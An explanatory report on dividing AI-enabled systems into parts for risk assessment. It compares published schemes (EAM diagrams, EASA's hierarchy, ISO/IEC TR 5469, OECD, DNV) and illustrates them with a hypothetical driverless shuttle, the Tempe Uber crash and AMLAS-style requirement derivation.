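# Dividing an AI system into parts for risk assessment

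## What is divided, and why the model alone is not enough

Risk assessment is a structured way to determine how a system could cause harm, how severe and likely the harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. In a system that uses artificial intelligence (AI), the trained model is rarely the only part. A driverless vehicle also has sensors, brakes and passengers, a diagnostic aid in a hospital has a screen and a doctor who reads it, and a software agent has tools it can call and files it can alter. Assessors therefore divide the system into parts, examine each one, and then try to combine the findings into a judgement about the whole system.

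The system has to be described before its risks can be assessed. *EAM Diagrams*, by Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and Zillner, points out that the methods in IEC 31010, an international standard on risk-assessment techniques, all start from some description of the system. If that description omits a part, such as a vehicle's brakes, none of the methods will add it.

### Hazard, failure and harm

In a risk assessment, assessors look for hazards, estimate the severity and likelihood of the harm each could lead to, and judge whether the risk is acceptable or needs treatment. Assessment is one part of risk management, which is the continuous work of keeping risks under control. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, observes that people often confuse the two. A company can have a well-documented risk management process and still never have assessed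 the system it is about to release.

Harm is actual injury or damage. A failure is the loss of a required function, or performance outside specified limits. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions.

Definitions of "hazard" vary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that advanced AI is safe, defines a hazard as any potential source of harm, which would include an icy road. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a set of slides on the hazard-analysis method STPA, defines it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when it coincides with worst-case conditions in the environment. The narrower definition is more useful for dividing a system into parts, because an assessor can do little about ice but can ask which parts of a vehicle allow it to travel too fast to stop on ice.

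A system can create a hazard without failing. A vehicle may change lane exactly as its designers specified and still force the car behind to brake hard. Some failures, meanwhile, endanger nobody, as when a vehicle will not start in its depot. Khlaaf uses the lane change to show why safety needs its own requirements. The vehicle is required to take up the right lane for a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what past disasters can teach AI developers. They hold that many accidents happen while everything in the system works as intended. An assessor who searches only for failures will miss those accidents.

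For the estimate itself, Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a US Department of Transportation white paper, give the usual formula:

R = P × S

Here R is the risk, P the probability of the hazardous event and S the severity of its outcome, with P and S measured on scales suited to the industry. In Khlaaf's worked example, a language model produces text that disadvantages some groups of people. She rates the severity "critical" and the likelihood "occasional", meaning between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Carmakers split the probability into exposure (how often the vehicle is in the dangerous situation) and controllability (how readily someone can still avert the harm). Neither is a property of a trained model. Yu and colleagues add that P is hard to estimate for AI because many hazards come from inputs that nobody considered in training.

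### Model, AI component and AI-enabled system

The *model* is the trained mathematical function that turns an input into an output. In a person detector, it takes a camera image and returns a set of locations, each with a score for how likely it is that a person is there. The *AI component* is the model together with the software and hardware that run it. The *AI-enabled system* is the whole arrangement of AI components, other technology and people that does a job. These terms closely follow Yu and colleagues, except that their definition of the system names only software and hardware. This report's definition includes people from the start because that is simpler, and Yu and colleagues themselves insist elsewhere that no assessment is complete without the human elements.

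The EU AI Act similarly treats models as essential components of AI systems but not as AI systems on their own. The European Commission reasons that an AI agent, which typically contains a general-purpose model, counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface. The Act gives model providers and system providers different obligations, which is one reason *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reviews competing definitions.

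Outside the law, people use the term "AI system" more loosely. When Schnitzer and colleagues write about the AI system in a driverless vehicle, they mean the software that detects people, and they treat the rest of the vehicle as its environment. Kroll and colleagues use the term for the whole deployment, including procurement practices, staff incentives and political-economic forces. Two assessors could therefore both report that "the AI system" is acceptable after examining almost entirely different things.

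Most published test results, such as accuracy, benchmark scores and resistance to distorted inputs, describe the model, which is only one component of the system. Kroll and colleagues regard these results as necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety. One reason is that the harm a model's errors cause depends on how the system uses the model. The same person detector, with the same error rate, could dim a vehicle's headlights or operate its brakes. Yu and colleagues therefore sort AI components by role, from supporting functions such as entertainment to safety-critical ones such as obstacle detection, and call for much stricter risk reduction for the latter.

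### Where to draw the boundary

The *system boundary* is the line an assessor draws between the system being assessed and its environment. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) places this in the first step of a hazard analysis, when the assessor also identifies losses and hazards, before studying how the parts control one another.

A risk assessment that covers too little of a system can miss dangers. Kroll and colleagues recount how Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. The subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. The case did not involve AI, but people reason the same way about AI when they treat a new system as safe because one part performed well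 elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, uses the term "abstraction error" in its glossary for the mistake of treating an evaluation of one component as sufficient to judge the overall risk.

A narrow assessment boundary can also leave out safeguards. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of railway stations with platform edge doors, which greatly reduce the risk that a train will hurt someone. An assessor who looked only at a driverless train's software would rate it as more dangerous than it is at such a station, and might then approve the same software for a line without doors.

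A boundary can also be too wide. If the system includes every incentive and political force that Kroll and colleagues list, an assessor has no obvious place to stop. Few organisations attempt anything so broad; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that audits of system safety and organisational safety are still uncommon in AI. A workable rule is to include whatever can change the chance that an error ends in harm, and to write down what remains outside. According to a summary by Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, the STPA Handbook similarly advises analysts to record any losses they exclude and to remember that losses may involve surroundings over which the designer has little or no control.

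### The seven parts

Seven parts cover most of what an AI risk assessment has to examine. They follow the order in which an error usually spreads, from the choices made before operation to the people it may reach. Some of the people and objects affected, such as pedestrians, are outside the system boundary, but an assessor has to list them because they can be harmed.

| Part | What it includes | What it contributes to risk |
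|---|---|---|
| Design inputs | Everything fixed before operation that shapes the model: requirements, data, training objective, training procedure, bought-in models | A gap or mistake here becomes an error in every copy of the model. |
| Operating inputs | What reaches the model in use: sensor readings, user text, retrieved documents, tool results | Poor, unfamiliar or hostile inputs can produce wrong outputs from a model that tested well. |
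| Model | The trained function, considered with the software and hardware that run it | It gives wrong outputs for some share of its inputs, including ordinary ones. |
| Outputs | The model's results and the output channel, the path by which they become a message, a command or an action | The channel determines whether an error stays in a log file or moves a machine. |
| Human interface | Displays, alarms and controls through which people receive outputs and can intervene | It affects whether anyone notices an error while there is still time to act. |
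| Affected objects | People, equipment, processes and surroundings that the outputs can change or harm | Their number and vulnerability largely set the severity. |
| Surrounding controls | Technical, human and organisational measures outside the AI component that limit, watch, correct or replace it | They lower the likelihood or severity of harm, unless they are missing, switched off or vulnerable to the same cause as the model. |

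### One detector error in a driverless shuttle

The running example is a hypothetical driverless shuttle, and its details and numbers are all illustrative. Schnitzer and colleagues' paper describes a vehicle with a camera, a system that detects people in danger zones, and a control system that responds. The shuttle adapts this design and adds a separate radar-triggered brake and a remote supervisor.

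The shuttle carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital at up to 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Its camera feeds the person detector, an AI component. When the detector reports a person in the danger zone ahead, the vehicle controller, which is conventional software, applies the brakes. The radar brake has its own sensor and does not use the detector's results. It stops the shuttle for any solid object within 20 metres. The supervisor sits in a control room, watches video from several shuttles and can send a stop command.

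Suppose the detector misses a man in a dark coat in every image until the shuttle reaches him. At its full speed of 10 metres per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop once the brakes are on.

If the man is on the pavement and stays there, nothing happens, and probably nobody learns of the error. If he is standing in the lane and the radar brake works, it triggers at 20 metres and engages 0.2 seconds later. The shuttle travels 2 metres in that time and another 10 while braking, so it stops 8 metres short of him, though a standing passenger may fall.

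Now suppose the radar brake is out of service. The supervisor sees the man on the screen when the shuttle is 40 metres away. Video lag, recognition and the stop command together take 2 seconds, during which the shuttle travels 20 metres. It then brakes and stops with 10 metres to spare. But if the supervisor is busy with another shuttle and looks back only when the gap is 20 metres, the shuttle reaches the man before it starts to brake and hits him at full speed, which may well kill him.

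The detector made the same error in all four cases. Its miss rate on a test set would also be the same, so an assessor could not tell which case to expect by testing the detector alone. The assessor also needs to find out how often people stand in the lane, how often the radar brake is out of service and how many screens the supervisor has to watch.

A real crash had much the same structure. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle controlled by its automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each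 switch it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The consequences of that error depended on other parts of the system. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, and not to brake at full force just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. The operator in the driver's seat was looking down towards her phone. The automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving.

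Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking active and no reaction from the driver. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three; the real car hit her at 39 mph. The simulation probably overstates how well the braking would have worked, because it assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The real car was also travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the braking would have started, slightly above the 43 mph limit of Volvo's pedestrian function. Uber could not simply have left both systems on, since the two companies considered them incompatible. Their radars shared frequencies, and the brake module could not rank two sets of commands. Even so, the NTSB seems right to have found that the danger from the driving system's known limitations depended on the redundancies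 and other safeguards around it.

People can also get hurt when detection works. In August 2021, one of Toyota's self-driving e-Palette shuttles struck and injured a visually impaired athlete at the Paralympic village in Tokyo. According to Toyota (2021), the vehicle had detected a person at a junction and stopped, and an operator then judged the way clear and set it moving again. The news site Verdict quoted Toyota as saying that the sensor detected the pedestrian and that both the automatic brake and the operator's emergency brake came on, but that the vehicle and the pedestrian made contact before the vehicle stopped. Toyota also said that the two guides at the junction could not watch everyone moving through it. This is the manufacturer's account, but if it is accurate, a better person detector would have made little difference.

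Training cannot eliminate a model's errors. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the US National Academies find that machine-learning components have significant error rates, partly because sensors never capture the whole scene and partly because the methods are statistical. They conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that engineers must design the rest of the system to account for this.

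Specialists disagree about how much an assessor can learn about a system's risk from its parts. Schnitzer and colleagues report that some sources of risk arise in particular components, such as a dataset or a model, and others only at the level of the system, and that the best place to reduce a risk may not be where it arises. Yu and colleagues want assessors to examine component hazards to decide what to fix first, and the whole system to decide whether it meets its safety requirements. Kroll and colleagues call it "tempting" to break AI systems into a general architecture but decline to do so, because they think safety emerges from how the parts interact and an analysis of it need not depend on any particular list of parts.

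## Published schemes for drawing the parts

A list of parts does not show how the parts connect. Several organisations have published schemes for drawing or layering a system that contains AI, each for its own purpose. An aviation regulator needs to know which safety guidance applies to each part of an aircraft, while a ministry may want to compare a driverless shuttle with a program that approves loans. Schnitzer and colleagues designed EAM diagrams specifically for risk assessors and give exact rules for part of the scheme.

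### EAM diagrams and the system's environment

Schnitzer and colleagues started from unstructured interviews with data scientists about the risks of their AI projects. From these they drew five requirements for a system description:

- It should suit many kinds of AI.
- Two people who describe the same system should arrive at nearly the same result.
- An assessor should be able to attach each source of risk to a part of the system.
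- The notation should stay close to established practice.
- The description should cover what is peculiar to machine learning, especially its dependence on data.

Older methods met some of these requirements. Simon Brown's C4 model draws ordinary software at four levels of detail, from its surroundings down to its code, but it does not cover model training. Datasheets and model cards, common forms of AI documentation, describe a dataset or a model but not the rest of the system. EAM diagrams borrow the idea of levels from C4 and use three: environment, architecture and modelling. An assessor can attach existing datasheets and model cards to an EAM diagram by reference.

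The environment diagram has five elements. It shows the AI system, here only the detection software, in its surroundings, which include the shuttle's brakes and supervisor, and the street.

| Element | What the assessor records | In the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | What the developer wants the system to do, as concretely as possible | Report people in the danger zone ahead so that the vehicle controller can brake |
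| Operational conditions | The conditions the designers allow for; in transport, usually a reference to the operational design domain | The route from station to hospital, speeds up to 10 metres per second, stated limits on light and weather |
| Interfaces | Where the system exchanges data with its surroundings | The camera and the vehicle controller |
| Input and output data | The content and type of the data | Images in, a stop signal out |
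| Stakeholder groups | Users, overseers and affected people, with any traits that matter for risk | Passengers, pedestrians, the remote supervisor |

Each element helps an assessor include or exclude particular risks. A precise purpose matters most when the system uses a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks, because the task largely determines the risk. The type of output matters because a model that generates text can invent facts, whereas one that sorts images into two classes cannot. The risks of misuse also depend on whether the system is open to the public or only to trained staff.

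The shuttle's radar brake has no obvious place in this diagram. It is not an interface, because it exchanges nothing with the detector, and it is not a stakeholder. Schnitzer and colleagues' example of platform edge doors shows that they want assessors to know about such safeguards. An assessor can list the brake under operational conditions, but no element of the diagram prompts them to. The stakeholder groups also include only people, so the assessor would have to think of adding a parked car or a guide dog.

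### The architecture diagram and its rules

The architecture diagram follows data through the AI system while it is running, and leaves out training. It has two kinds of element, components and data. Components transform data, and the diagram distinguishes trained models from everything else, such as conventional software and storage. The data elements are of four types: input data, output data, intermediate data that passes between components, and "AI system data". The last type is static data that the system already holds, such as the documents from which a question-answering system retrieves passages. (In the seven-part division, retrieved documents count as operating inputs.)

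For the shuttle, the diagram could look like this, with components in italics:

camera image → *image preparation* → prepared image → *person detector* → locations of people → *zone check* → stop signal

danger-zone outline → *zone check*

The person detector is the only trained model. The zone check is conventional software that compares the locations with a stored outline of the danger zone, and that outline is AI system data.

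Schnitzer and colleagues also state the rules mathematically. The diagram is a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of elements and E is the set of arrows between them. Vc is the set of components and Vd is the set of data elements. Vin, Vi, Vs and Vout are the input, intermediate, system and output data. In(v) is the number of elements with an arrow into v, and Out(v) is the number of elements that v points to.

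| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V = Vc ∪ Vd, without overlap | Every element is either a component or data. |
| Vd = Vin ∪ Vi ∪ Vs ∪ Vout, without overlap | Every data element has exactly one of the four types. |
| Every arrow in E lies in (Vd × Vc) ∪ (Vc × Vd) | Arrows run from data to a component or from a component to data. |
| Out(v) > 0 for every v in Vc | Every component produces something. |
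| In(v) = 0 for every v in Vin or Vs | No component produces input data or system data. |
| Out(v) = 0 for every v in Vout | No component reads output data. |
| In(v) > 0 and Out(v) > 0 for every v in Vi | Some component produces each piece of intermediate data, and some component reads it. |

The third condition requires data and components to alternate along every path, so the assessor must state what passes between two components. Many informal drawings show only an unlabelled arrow there. The prose version of the rules also requires every component to receive data as well as produce it.

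Suppose the engineers add a lens check to the shuttle. This conventional software reads the camera image and scores how dirty the lens is. The engineers draw the score as intermediate data, but no arrow leaves it, so Out(v) is 0, which breaks the last condition. The mistake in the drawing may well reflect a mistake in the shuttle, where the lens check works but nothing uses its result. If mud covers the lens, the detector finds nobody and the shuttle keeps going. The engineers could fix this by feeding the score to the zone check and programming that check to send the stop signal when the lens is too dirty.

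The rules miss some similar errors. If the engineers had labelled the score as output data, the diagram would have passed, even if the vehicle controller never read the score. The rules also do not require a component to produce each output. A diagram could therefore show a "detector fault" warning that no part of the software generates, and an assessor might count it as a safeguard. Two more conditions would catch this kind of error: In(v) > 0 for output data, and Out(v) > 0 for input data and system data.

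Another limitation is that the architecture diagram can show a loop between components inside the AI system, but not one that runs through the outside world, because no component may read output data. Many systems affect their own later inputs. When the shuttle brakes, the next camera image changes, and a software agent may edit a file and read it again a minute later. Leaving out these loops matters little for the shuttle's detector, but they may account for much of what an agent does.

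### The modelling diagram

The modelling diagram shows how the developers produced each trained model. Its arrows show the order of the steps instead of the flow of data. It records three sets of data: training data, which the learning algorithm uses to set the model's parameters; validation data, which developers use to compare versions and tune the settings they choose themselves; and test data, which they keep for a final evaluation. It also records the type of model, the learning method and the performance measures. Decision points mark where developers may return to an earlier step.

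The shuttle's diagram might include a decision point after validation. If the detector misses more than a set share of people in dark clothing, the developers go back and collect more images. After a collision with the man in the dark coat, an investigator could use the architecture diagram to find the component that missed him, and the modelling diagram to see whether anyone had checked for such cases.

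Schnitzer and colleagues set no strict rules for this diagram because development projects differ so much, and ask for comprehensive documentation instead. That is reasonable, but a modelling diagram without any test data would not break any rule.

### Evidence for EAM diagrams, and their admitted limits

Schnitzer and colleagues compare EAM diagrams with the C4 model and with AI FactSheets, a method for documenting AI services. They conclude that only EAM diagrams meet all five requirements. In their view, the other two are poorly suited to risk assessment, and C4 also neglects what is specific to AI. The comparison is weak evidence that the diagrams work, because the same researchers wrote the requirements, designed the diagrams to meet them and judged the result. They do not report how many data scientists they interviewed.

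Their paper contains no controlled test of whether the diagrams improve assessments. In such a test, two groups of assessors could examine the same system, with known hazards, and only one group would use the diagrams. The researchers would count the hazards each group found and record how long each group took.

Schnitzer and colleagues' claim that the elements and rules guarantee reproducibility looks too strong, and a simpler experiment could test it. One assessor might draw image preparation, person detector and zone check as three components, and another might merge them into one called "person detection". Both diagrams would satisfy every rule, but only the first would show where a faulty zone outline enters.

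Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Developers often lack information about models they buy in, and the scheme may not adequately represent systems that keep learning after deployment, because it assumes a strict division between development and operation. If the shuttle's operator retrained the detector every night on that day's images, the modelling diagram would soon describe a model no longer in use. The architecture diagram could not show the retraining because it excludes training. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest a fourth diagram for the continuous learning plan, but leave it to future work.

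*A Graphical Modeling Language for Artificial Intelligence Applications in Automation Systems* (2023) presents a notation for factory automation with seven kinds of function. These include "train", which adjusts a model's parameters using historical data, and "inference", which applies the trained model. A drawing in this notation could at least show a nightly retraining step. The notation also has a function for physical change, such as machining a workpiece, which EAM diagrams lack.

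### EASA's hierarchy for aircraft and air traffic

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides a system by containment, so its drawing shows what sits inside what. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA uses these levels:

- The *AI-based system* consists of subsystems, at least one of which uses AI.
- An *AI-based subsystem* contains at least one AI/ML constituent, alongside any conventional parts.
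- An *AI/ML constituent* is a bounded group of hardware and software that supports one function of the subsystem. It includes the conventional software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs.
- An *AI/ML item* is the specialised piece of hardware or software within the constituent that contains one or more models.

The hierarchy determines which guidance a manufacturer follows. Conventional subsystems and items stay under existing aviation guidance, and only the rest needs new guidance. EASA added the constituent as an extra level because its process for learning assurance did not fit the usual two levels of system and item. Learning assurance means evidence that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected.

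For the shuttle, the constituent would contain the image preparation, the person detector and the zone check, and the radar brake would be a conventional subsystem. The hierarchy therefore has a place for the brake, unlike the EAM environment diagram. But the hierarchy has no arrows for data or commands, so an assessor could not tell from it that the brake works independently of the detector.

Whether people count as part of the system depends on the branch of aviation. For equipment on board an aircraft, EASA cites a definition that covers inter-related items performing a function, while the definition it cites for air traffic management also includes procedures and human resources. In both cases, it asks applicants for a separate account of the end users, their tasks and how they will interact with the system. The guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so the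 problem of continued learning does not arise.

EASA is still turning this work into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that responds to the EU AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work, along with a proposed third issue of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026. The list includes neither a second proposal nor a final rule. The phase that includes this rulemaking runs until 2027, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative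 in Southeast Asia.

### The three stages in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly, such as a machine's emergency stop. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI in or around such functions. It offers a "three-stage realization principle" for cases where engineers cannot directly show that AI complies with existing functional-safety standards.

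Summaries disagree about what the stages are. One catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC report lists model creation, validation and execution. The text itself, which the Indian standards body adopted unchanged as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives different names:

1. data acquisition
2. knowledge induction from data and human knowledge
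3. processing and generation of outputs

The second stage includes training, and the third includes inference, the use of the trained model on new inputs. Validation is not a stage.

The stages are meant to produce acceptance criteria. For each stage, engineers choose desirable properties, identify the relevant topics and methods, and then decide what result would be good enough. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides on a late draft, lists measures of performance for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and entire datasets. The choice of measure matters for the shuttle. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image and finds him in the next, braking starts a fraction of a second late. If it misses him in every image, as with the man in the dark coat, it never triggers the brakes. Two detectors with very different patterns of misses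 could have the same miss rate per image, so a criterion for sequences of images would be more informative.

According to the notes in TR 5469, the stages do not describe a life cycle, and the drawing omits feedback loops, including those in which an AI system changes the real-world situation. A second drawing shows the technology behind a model as layers, from the application and the model down to machine code and computing hardware. Engineers can often check the lower layers with existing methods, even when they cannot check the model that way.

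TR 5469 also classifies AI by its role in safety. Level A1 covers AI that can make automated decisions within a safety-related system. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a protective system has to act. Level D covers AI that is sufficiently separated to have no effect on the safety function.

The shuttle's detector could fall under A1 or C. If the operator relies on the radar brake for safety, the detector is a candidate for C, because each missed pedestrian in the lane places another demand on the brake. If the shuttle may also run while the radar brake is out of service, the detector has to provide the protection itself, and A1 is more appropriate. The drawing is the same in both cases, so an assessor needs to know the operating rules to classify the detector. The example classification in TR 5469 allows a model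 to keep learning in operation only at level D.

A fuller document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. It has the same title as TR 5469 and comes from the same subcommittee, but it is a technical specification, which can set requirements. The Serbian standards institute lists ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples of application, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. TR 5469 remains in use, and the catalogue lists DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the German adoption from July 2025, as current.

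### The OECD's dimensions and DNV's levels

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published its Framework for the Classification of AI Systems in 2022, mainly to help policymakers compare systems. It sorts facts about a system under five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. The first covers users and others affected by the system. Economic context includes the sector and how critical the function is, and task and output includes how autonomously the system acts. A ministry could use these dimensions to see that the shuttle deserves more scrutiny than a music recommender. They would be less useful for finding a fault in the shuttle, because they do not trace how one part affects another. Two shuttles could receive the same classification even if only one had a radar brake.

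*Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a March 2026 position paper from the Norwegian assurance and risk management company DNV, uses broader levels: the AI component, the AI-enabled system, the operational context and governance. Assurance means giving grounds for confidence that a system is safe and reliable. DNV (2026) recommends modelling the entire system, including how the AI interacts with people, other components and its surroundings. DNV also has a recommended practice with almost the same title, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, which asks assessors to map the stakeholders and their concerns as well. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) build on this practice to develop a modular risk method in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*.

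In the shuttle, the detector is the AI component. The system level adds the vehicle, the radar brake and the supervisor, and the operational context level adds the road and the people on it. Governance would include the operator's decisions on how many shuttles one supervisor watches and whether a shuttle may run without its radar brake. EAM diagrams have no element for such decisions. However, DNV's levels are much coarser than EAM diagrams. An assessor can assign the radar brake to a level but has no rule for connecting it to other parts.

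### What each scheme shows

The table compares the seven parts with the main drawing or list of levels in each scheme. It doesn't cover the rest of each document, where EASA and ISO/IEC, for instance, discuss several of the missing parts.

| Part | EAM diagrams | EASA hierarchy | TR 5469 stages | OECD dimensions | DNV levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design inputs | Yes, except detailed requirements | No | Yes, as data and human knowledge | Partly, as data and model building | No separate level |
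| Operating inputs | Yes | No | Partly, with no stage of their own | Yes | No separate level |
| Model | Yes | Yes, with the hardware and software around it | Yes, through training and inference | Yes | Yes, within the AI component |
| Outputs | Yes, up to the edge of the AI system | No | Yes, but not their effects | Yes, including autonomy | No separate level |
| Human interface | Partly, as an interface and a stakeholder group | No | No | Users only | Partly, within the system |
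| Affected objects | People only | No | No | Yes | Partly, within the context |
| Surrounding controls | Human oversight; others only if the assessor adds them | Conventional subsystems, not marked as controls | No | No | Partly, within system and governance |

The model is the only part that all five schemes clearly show. They show surrounding controls least clearly, although these controls decided the outcome in the shuttle example and in the Tempe crash. An assessor who uses any of these schemes should therefore add the controls. Control diagrams are better for this than EAM diagrams because they show commands and feedback, whereas EAM diagrams show data.

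Combining schemes makes sense for a system like the shuttle. An assessor can use DNV's levels to help decide where to draw the system boundary, then use an EAM architecture diagram to trace the data through the AI component. A drawing shows only how the parts are arranged, so the assessor also has to record their condition beside it, such as whether the radar brake is working, and update the record when that changes.

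## Design inputs: requirements, data and training

The shuttle's person detector is a single box in an architecture diagram. Engineers settle most of what the detector does before the shuttle first runs. They decide which hazards it must help to prevent, the conditions it must work in, the examples it learns from and the errors that count most in training. Each decision builds on earlier ones, so an early mistake can go undetected through every later check. If the detector's safety requirement is wrong, the shuttle will be dangerous even if the detector is trained well on good data and passes every test.

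Two methods help an assessor trace this chain. One is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage the developers write part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that the whole process produces 34 items of evidence.

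The other method is EASA's learning assurance. The manufacturer must find and correct errors in the learning process and show that the AI component performs at a specified level, handles inputs that were not in its training data, and keeps working when conditions vary. EASA draws the process as a W-shaped diagram, adapted from the V-shaped one for conventional development, in which engineers work down from requirements to design and back up through testing. The manufacturer verifies the model after training and again after implementing it for operation.

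In both methods, information also flows back up the chain. If the engineers discover that the detector works only with a clean lens, they have a new requirement for the vehicle, and the people who assess the vehicle need to know. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements, at the top of the chain, as an input and records the assumption that they are correct, so an assessor has to check them separately.

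### From hazard to requirement

One hazard for the shuttle is getting so close to a person in its lane that it can no longer stop. Suppose half a second passes between the camera taking an image and the brakes engaging. At 10 metres per second, the shuttle covers 5 metres in that time and then needs 10 metres to stop. The engineers therefore require the detector to report any person in the danger zone before the gap falls to 15 metres.

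An assessor should ask for this calculation and the assumptions behind it. The 10-metre braking distance is based on braking at 5 metres per second squared, which may be realistic only on a dry road. If the shuttle also runs in rain and can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres to stop, and the detector has to report the person at 25 metres. A detector that reports at 15 metres would still meet its requirement, but in the rain the shuttle would hit the person at about 7 metres per second.

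Hawkins and colleagues allow engineers to set less demanding requirements for the AI component where a conventional part provides redundancy. The radar brake could justify a less demanding requirement for the detector, but only if the shuttle never runs without the brake.

The engineers then have to translate the requirement into something they can measure on a model. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must identify pedestrians at a crossing, and their correct positions, from 50 metres away. This becomes a set of narrower requirements for the model. The box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit, its position may be off by at most 5 pixels, and the model must identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must also work across a defined range of lighting and for any pose.

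Meaning can get lost in this translation. If "accuracy" is the share of images the model gets right, and only 5% of images contain a person, a model that never reports anyone scores 0.95 and passes. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. They suggest having experts review the requirements and simulating a system that exactly meets them. The simulation would expose the shuttle's braking mistake if it included rain.

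### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as the shuttle's route, speed and limits on light and weather. The AI component needs its own, more detailed version, because it gets information about its surroundings only through its sensors. Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle, but EASA uses it only for the AI component and calls the system's conditions the "operational domain".

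The component's domain includes properties of the sensor, such as a camera's contrast or blur from vibration. It also describes outside conditions as they appear in the data. With a typical camera, "a person 25 metres away" might become "a figure about 70 pixels tall". The component's ranges may be narrower than the system's. If the shuttle is permitted to run in light fog but the detector is not, an assessor should ask what protects pedestrians in fog. Occasionally a range is wider, because training on more varied data can improve the model.

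The most serious error here is to leave out a condition that matters. Engineers would then have no reason to collect data for it, and no monitor would warn when the system encounters it.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), worked through this derivation in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Their example was PYCASX, an experimental system that advises pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions. Existing systems look up their advice in precalculated tables, which are hard to fit into the memory of certified aircraft computers, so PYCASX uses neural networks to compress the tables.

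The researchers first described the intended operation, in which PYCASX is a last resort in one class of European airspace, both aircraft broadcast their positions, and the pilots check that they can follow the advice safely before acting on it. They used this description and the relevant standards to list conditions for the whole system, including altitudes of 10,000 to 66,000 feet and climb or descent rates of up to 5,000 feet per minute. They then divided the system into functions and found that only the one that chooses the advice used AI. One network gives vertical advice and another gives horizontal advice, so each needed its own operational design domain.

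They decided which conditions mattered to the network. Absolute altitude didn't matter to the vertical network, but the difference in altitude between the two aircraft did. They derived the range of that difference from the maximum vertical rate and the longest warning time, 60 seconds. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, each at 5,000 feet per minute, the difference changes by 10,000 feet in that time, so the range is plus or minus 10,000 feet. An engineer can use this range to plan data collection, which would be difficult with the original altitude limits.

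The result was more detailed than an earlier domain for the same kind of system, which had six attributes. The new table for the horizontal network has 18, although the paper's text says 16. The earlier domain did not specify the type of aircraft, so helicopter data could have entered the training set. It also omitted how fast the aircraft must be able to turn, which can change the best advice.

The exercise also shows that a traceable domain can be unrealistic. Werner and colleagues assume that GPS has no error and, in line with earlier research, that pilots react in zero seconds. At the highest vertical closing rate, the vertical gap shrinks by more than 800 feet if a pilot takes 5 seconds to react. Both assumptions are listed in the table, so an assessor can at least challenge them.

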